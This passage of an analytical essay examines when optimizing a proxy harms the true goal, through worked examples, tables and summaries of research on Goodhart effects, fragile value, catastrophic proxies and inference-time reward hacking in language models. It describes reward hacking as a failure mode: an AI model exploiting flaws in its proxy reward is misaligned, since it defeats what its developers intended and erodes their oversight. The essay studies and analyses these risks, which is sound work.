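The guarantee holds only if the agent does nothing the reference policy never does, because the true reward for such actions could be arbitrarily bad. It also requires the right value of r, which nobody knows in practice. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. In five test environments, including traffic control and a simulated pandemic, their agents had better worst-case returns than those of an earlier method and remained competitive on the true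 reward. The worst-case result is less impressive than it sounds, because they trained the agents to improve it and left out of the calculation any episodes in which an agent did something the reference policy never did. They warn that if the range of possible true rewards is too broad, the agent may become too cautious.

### When the proxy neglects part of the goal

The reader who objected to the scaling still thought reverse Goodhart problems were possible, and gave an example in which the true goal is V = X² + Y and the proxy is U = X. The proxy ignores Y, but this matters less in relative terms as X increases. The reader attributed the ordinary Goodhart problem to ending up above the range in which a proxy is valid, and the reverse problem to starting below it.

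The reader admitted that the example needs some assumption about the available actions. Suppose that X and Y compete for a fixed budget, X + Y = 10. Then V = X² + 10 − X, and its slope is 2X − 1:

| X (the proxy) | Y | True goal (V) | Slope of V against U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 19 |

The goal V dips slightly, recovers by X = 1, and then outpaces the proxy. Someone who started at X = 0 and tried to raise V directly in small steps would stay there, because the first step lowers V. Raising X instead would carry them through the dip to the best outcome.

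The proxy can meet the scaling condition here as well. Adding 9 to it makes it equal V at X = 1, where both rise at the same rate. The goal minus the proxy is then (X − 1)², which is never negative, so X + 9 is a lower bound on V. As X increased from 0, V therefore could not have dipped more than 1 below its starting value.

A different budget changes the available actions and reverses the result, even though the goal and the proxy stay the same. If each unit of X requires giving up 20 units of Y, so that 20X + Y = 200, then V falls throughout the range, from 200 at X = 0 to 100 at X = 10.

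The reader gave the everyday example of a game with a beginner strategy and an expert strategy, where skill at the expert strategy is the proxy for skill at the game. With a fixed amount of practice time, a player who switches to the expert strategy may lose more often at first but later improve much faster than one who keeps to the beginner strategy.

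## What must be true of human values for damage to be expected

Since V and its mirror image V′ share the same proxy, U, Armstrong concludes in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that people who expect damage must "know something special" about V and U. That knowledge has to make V a more believable goal than V′.

### When an error and its opposite are equally likely

Armstrong worked out the reasoning in his 2019 post with the nail factory. Suppose an agent wants to maximize V = U + W. It knows the proxy U exactly but is unsure about the error term W, and considers every possible W as likely as its opposite, −W. For any policy, the possible errors cancel in pairs, so the expected value of V is U. The agent should therefore maximize U as hard as it can.

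Now suppose that maximizing U does damage, in the sense that V ends up lower than under some default policy, such as doing nothing:

U(maximizer) + W(maximizer) < U(default) + W(default).

Rearranging gives

W(default) − W(maximizer) > U(maximizer) − U(default) ≥ 0.

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because no policy scores higher on U than the one that maximizes it. Damage therefore requires the error term W to fall by more than the proxy rises. When W falls, −W rises by the same amount, so W and −W cannot both cause damage. Since the two are equally likely, the probability of damage is at most one half.

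For example, suppose that maximizing U raises it by 10, and that the fall in W is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 20. The probability of damage is then about 31%. With a standard deviation of 200, it is about 48%. In both cases, V is still expected to rise by 10. Someone who thinks damage is more likely than not, or who expects a loss on average, must believe that some errors are more likely than their opposites.

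Armstrong then asked what the agent should do if it knows only that maximizing U would do damage. The errors that remain possible no longer average to zero, so the agent should maximize U plus their average, which lowers the score of the U-maximizing policy. A commenter replied that the agent might find a very different policy that also scores very high on U and exploits the proxy in another way. Knowing that one policy is harmful is little evidence about another unless their errors are related. Armstrong agreed that one bit of information can't help much.

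### Diminishing returns and fragile value

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) looked for the knowledge that breaks the symmetry. He began with a robot on a row of three squares. Only one of the two end squares earns a point for each turn the robot stands on it, and the robot thinks there is a 50.1% chance that it's the left one. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

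That looks unfair to someone who cares only about the right square. But they would have accepted the policy before knowing which square the robot would favor, if they thought both equally likely. It gives them an even chance of getting a point every turn, for an average of half a point per turn. A robot that constantly walked back and forth would be on the right square only one turn in four.

The answer changes when returns diminish. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(ln n + 1) points, which is about 0.13 after 1,000 turns. If the robot also values earlier rewards slightly more than later ones, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares forever, even if it thinks one of them is very unlikely to count. Armstrong thinks human preferences also have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is not as good as one with both.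 He expects that if two small changes to the world cancel out, making both a million times larger will typically leave the world much worse.

He lists four conditions under which people needn't worry unduly about Goodhart effects:

1. The AI maximizes a probability-weighted mix of the candidate reward functions, and not just the likeliest one.
2. The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and nothing unfairly lowers its probability.
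3. The candidates share a common scale, so that one that easily reaches huge values doesn't dominate.
4. If the ideal reward function has diminishing returns, the learning process explicitly includes them.

Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to ensure. Proxies tend to be too simple, and a learning process that penalizes complexity will give the ideal function too low a probability. An AI that maximizes a single fixed proxy fails this condition unless the proxy happens to be ideal. A reader added that the fourth condition is also hard to ensure, since a wrong guess about how fast returns diminish causes milder versions of the same problem.

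When some of the conditions fail, compromises can limit the harm. Suppose the robot can also stand on a square that earns 0.7 points if left counts and 0.5 if right counts. The expected reward there is 0.60, against 0.501 on the left square, so the robot chooses the compromise and earns something either way. But if another square earns 1.5 points if left counts and loses 0.1 if right counts, its expected reward is 0.70, and the robot chooses it over the compromise.

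In the 2021 discussion, Armstrong suggested a related explanation, the fragility of value. This is the idea that a small change to what an optimizer values, such as leaving out one component, can lead to a world that people would find nearly worthless. In a simple case, two components, x and y, compete for a fixed budget, x + y = 10. The proxy is U = x, and both components start at 5.

| x (the proxy) | y | V = min(x, y) | V = x + y | V = max(x, y) |
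|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If people need both components, V is the smaller of the two and falls from 5 to 0. If either one is enough, V is the larger of the two and rises from 5 to 10. The proxy, the budget and the optimizer's behavior are the same in both cases. Expecting damage here therefore means believing that human values are more like the minimum than the maximum.

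Armstrong added that whether value is fragile depends on the variables used to describe it. He mentioned smooth minimums, which approximate the smaller of two numbers without a sharp corner. If the proxy were a smooth minimum of x and y, an optimizer could not raise it far by sacrificing one for the other. Fragile value is therefore a reason to expect damage from proxies that track some components of value and ignore others.

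### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this idea into a general model. People want more of several features of the world, but increasing any of them uses limited resources. The proxy depends on only some of these features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were higher, the optimizer could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and score better.

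The proof assumes that every omitted feature competes with the proxy for resources. This assumption would fail if, for example, well-rested workers made more shoes, because a factory that maximized its output would then not cut their rest to the minimum.

Even when omitted features fall to their minimum, the result may be harmless, as it is when V is the larger of x and y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions that guarantee harm. The first is compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either requires more resources than are available or is worse than any chosen level of V. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. Compactness follows if, among other things, the value added by each further unit of resources used on a feature shrinks toward zero. This is close to Armstrong's point about diminishing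 returns.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm unless omitted features can fall far enough, and perhaps they can't. It is too strong because it excludes any goal with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

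- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state where V is as high as possible, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state where that feature is at its minimum has a lower V than the present state.

Maximizing the proxy does not reach the best outcome under Minimal Balance. Under Actual Balance, it eventually makes V lower than it was at the start, which is damage as defined by the inequality above.

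In Neth's example, x is happiness, y is beauty, the true goal is V = x + y, and the proxy is U = x. Neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. V is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Maximizing U drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25, so V ends at about 4.25. This is a drop from 6 if the world starts at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it starts at (2, 2). Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

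The start at (2, 2) leaves resources unused, and an optimizer might use those first. It would then reach (4, 2), where V is 6, and go on to give up the last two units of beauty for another quarter unit of happiness. V falls steeply as U rises in that last stretch, so this is an ordinary Goodhart problem even though the world ends up slightly better than it began. If beauty could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.7 from either starting point.

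In this example, each unit of either feature is worth the same however much of it there already is. The damage arises because each further unit takes twice the resources of the one before. The special knowledge that Armstrong asks for may therefore be partly about how quickly those resource needs grow, and not only about human values.

Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so cutting everything the proxy ignores would make it worse. That is plausible for a prosperous society that maximizes GDP, but less convincing for a very poor one, which is closer to the start at (2, 2). The result also applies only to the long run and gives no estimate of how much optimization it takes before V drops below its starting value.

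### Possible and likely catastrophes

A proxy that covers everything people care about can still lead to bad outcomes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine developers who test a proxy before letting an agent optimize the world for it. They call a proxy catastrophic if maximizing it pushes V to its lowest possible value.

In the simplest model, the world has finitely many states, both V and the proxy rate them from 0 to 1, and people consider no state perfect. A catastrophic proxy can then pass the test if the test allows even one wrong state. For example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People rate the four settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. If a proxy rates the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1, an optimizer will choose the crash.

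The test can safely tolerate more error if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about all of those states too. In a continuous world, no amount of tolerance is safe, because however strict the test is, some proxy passes it by matching V almost everywhere but having a narrow spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include every feature but trade them off differently from people. With the wrong weights, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

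These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophic proxy requires assumptions about which errors are likely. In the railway example, suppose an error affects one setting at random and replaces its rating with a random number between 0 and 1. The setting that causes the crash gets the highest rating only if the error affects that setting (a 1 in 4 chance) and the new rating is above 0.9 (a 1 in 10 chance), so the probability of catastrophe is 2.5%.

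With more options, the same kind of error becomes much more dangerous. Suppose there are a million states, none of them worth more than 0.9, and errors replace the ratings of a random 1% of them. About 1,000 states then have mistaken ratings above 0.9, so the optimizer will almost certainly choose one of these, which amounts to picking a state at random. If similar states instead have similar errors, this need not happen. Much of the disagreement about the likelihood of damage is therefore about how errors are distributed.

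Whether to expect damage also depends on how good a random choice would be. The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is of interest only if the present world is far better than what a capable agent would produce by maximizing an objective unrelated to human preferences. The paper compares a robot with random controls, which falls over and does little harm, to a superintelligent robot with a random objective, which might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Both this condition and the repaired law's assumption that V starts above its mean are claims about people's current situation.

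### What a developer would have to know

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from a language model, so a larger n means stronger optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for which of the four patterns mentioned earlier the average true reward will follow as n grows. A developer would arrange the answers from lowest to highest proxy score and check whether the true reward rises or falls at each end.

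| True reward at the lowest proxy scores | True reward at the highest proxy scores | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rises throughout |
| Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises |
| Falling | Falling | Falls throughout |

Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, but it holds only if the true reward changes direction at most once between the two ends. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 for the bottom 90% of answers by proxy score, 1 for the next 9.9%, 0 for nearly all of the top 0.1%, and 1 again for the top one in a million. The average true reward is about 0.55 for a single answer, 0.95 for the highest-scoring of 50, 0.01 for the highest-scoring of 10,000, and almost 1 for the highest-scoring of ten million. The table can also mislead when the true reward peaks at a very low proxy score, because even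 choosing the higher-scoring of two answers may lower the average true reward.

The developer therefore has to know the true reward of the answers with the highest proxy scores, which are the rarest. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the proxy and outscores every answer that doesn't. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will be one of these only 1% of the time, so a test with 100 answers would look fine. With 10,000 answers, the chance is 63%.

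Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best strength of selection, but it needs true-reward scores for a sample of answers. In their experiments with trained proxies, an established reward model supplied these scores, and they had 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the proxy and the true reward conflicted throughout, the best choice was not to select at all. Developers rarely have a trustworthy score for the true goal, and a stronger model used as a judge makes errors too, as in the rubric experiment.

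The possibility of a reverse case therefore doesn't justify optimizing a proxy hard, especially since what people know about human values suggests that the ordinary case, where optimization does damage, is more likely. A proof that the proxy is a lower bound on the goal would be a much better reason for confidence.

Even someone who considers the two cases equally likely should raise U in steps and check V. Suppose that beyond the familiar range, each unit of U changes V by either 2.5 or −0.5, with equal probability. Raising U by 10 without checking raises V by 10 on average. Raising U by 1 first, and continuing to 10 only if V rose, raises V by 25 half the time and lowers it by 0.5 otherwise, for an average gain of 12.25.

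Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a more ambitious version, in which people keep replacing the proxy. Each new proxy covers the features that currently bring the most and the least value per unit of resources, while all other features stay fixed. Under their assumptions, this procedure leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that it requires measuring every feature and its importance, and that people use proxies because they can't do that.

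His own suggestion is to stop when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. People would only need to know whether V is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult, because harm may appear late and unrelated events may hide it or look like it. In the example with two slopes, checking after the first unit does not help if the effect on V becomes visible only after U has risen by the full 10. If the optimizer is an AI system, it must also let people switch it off.
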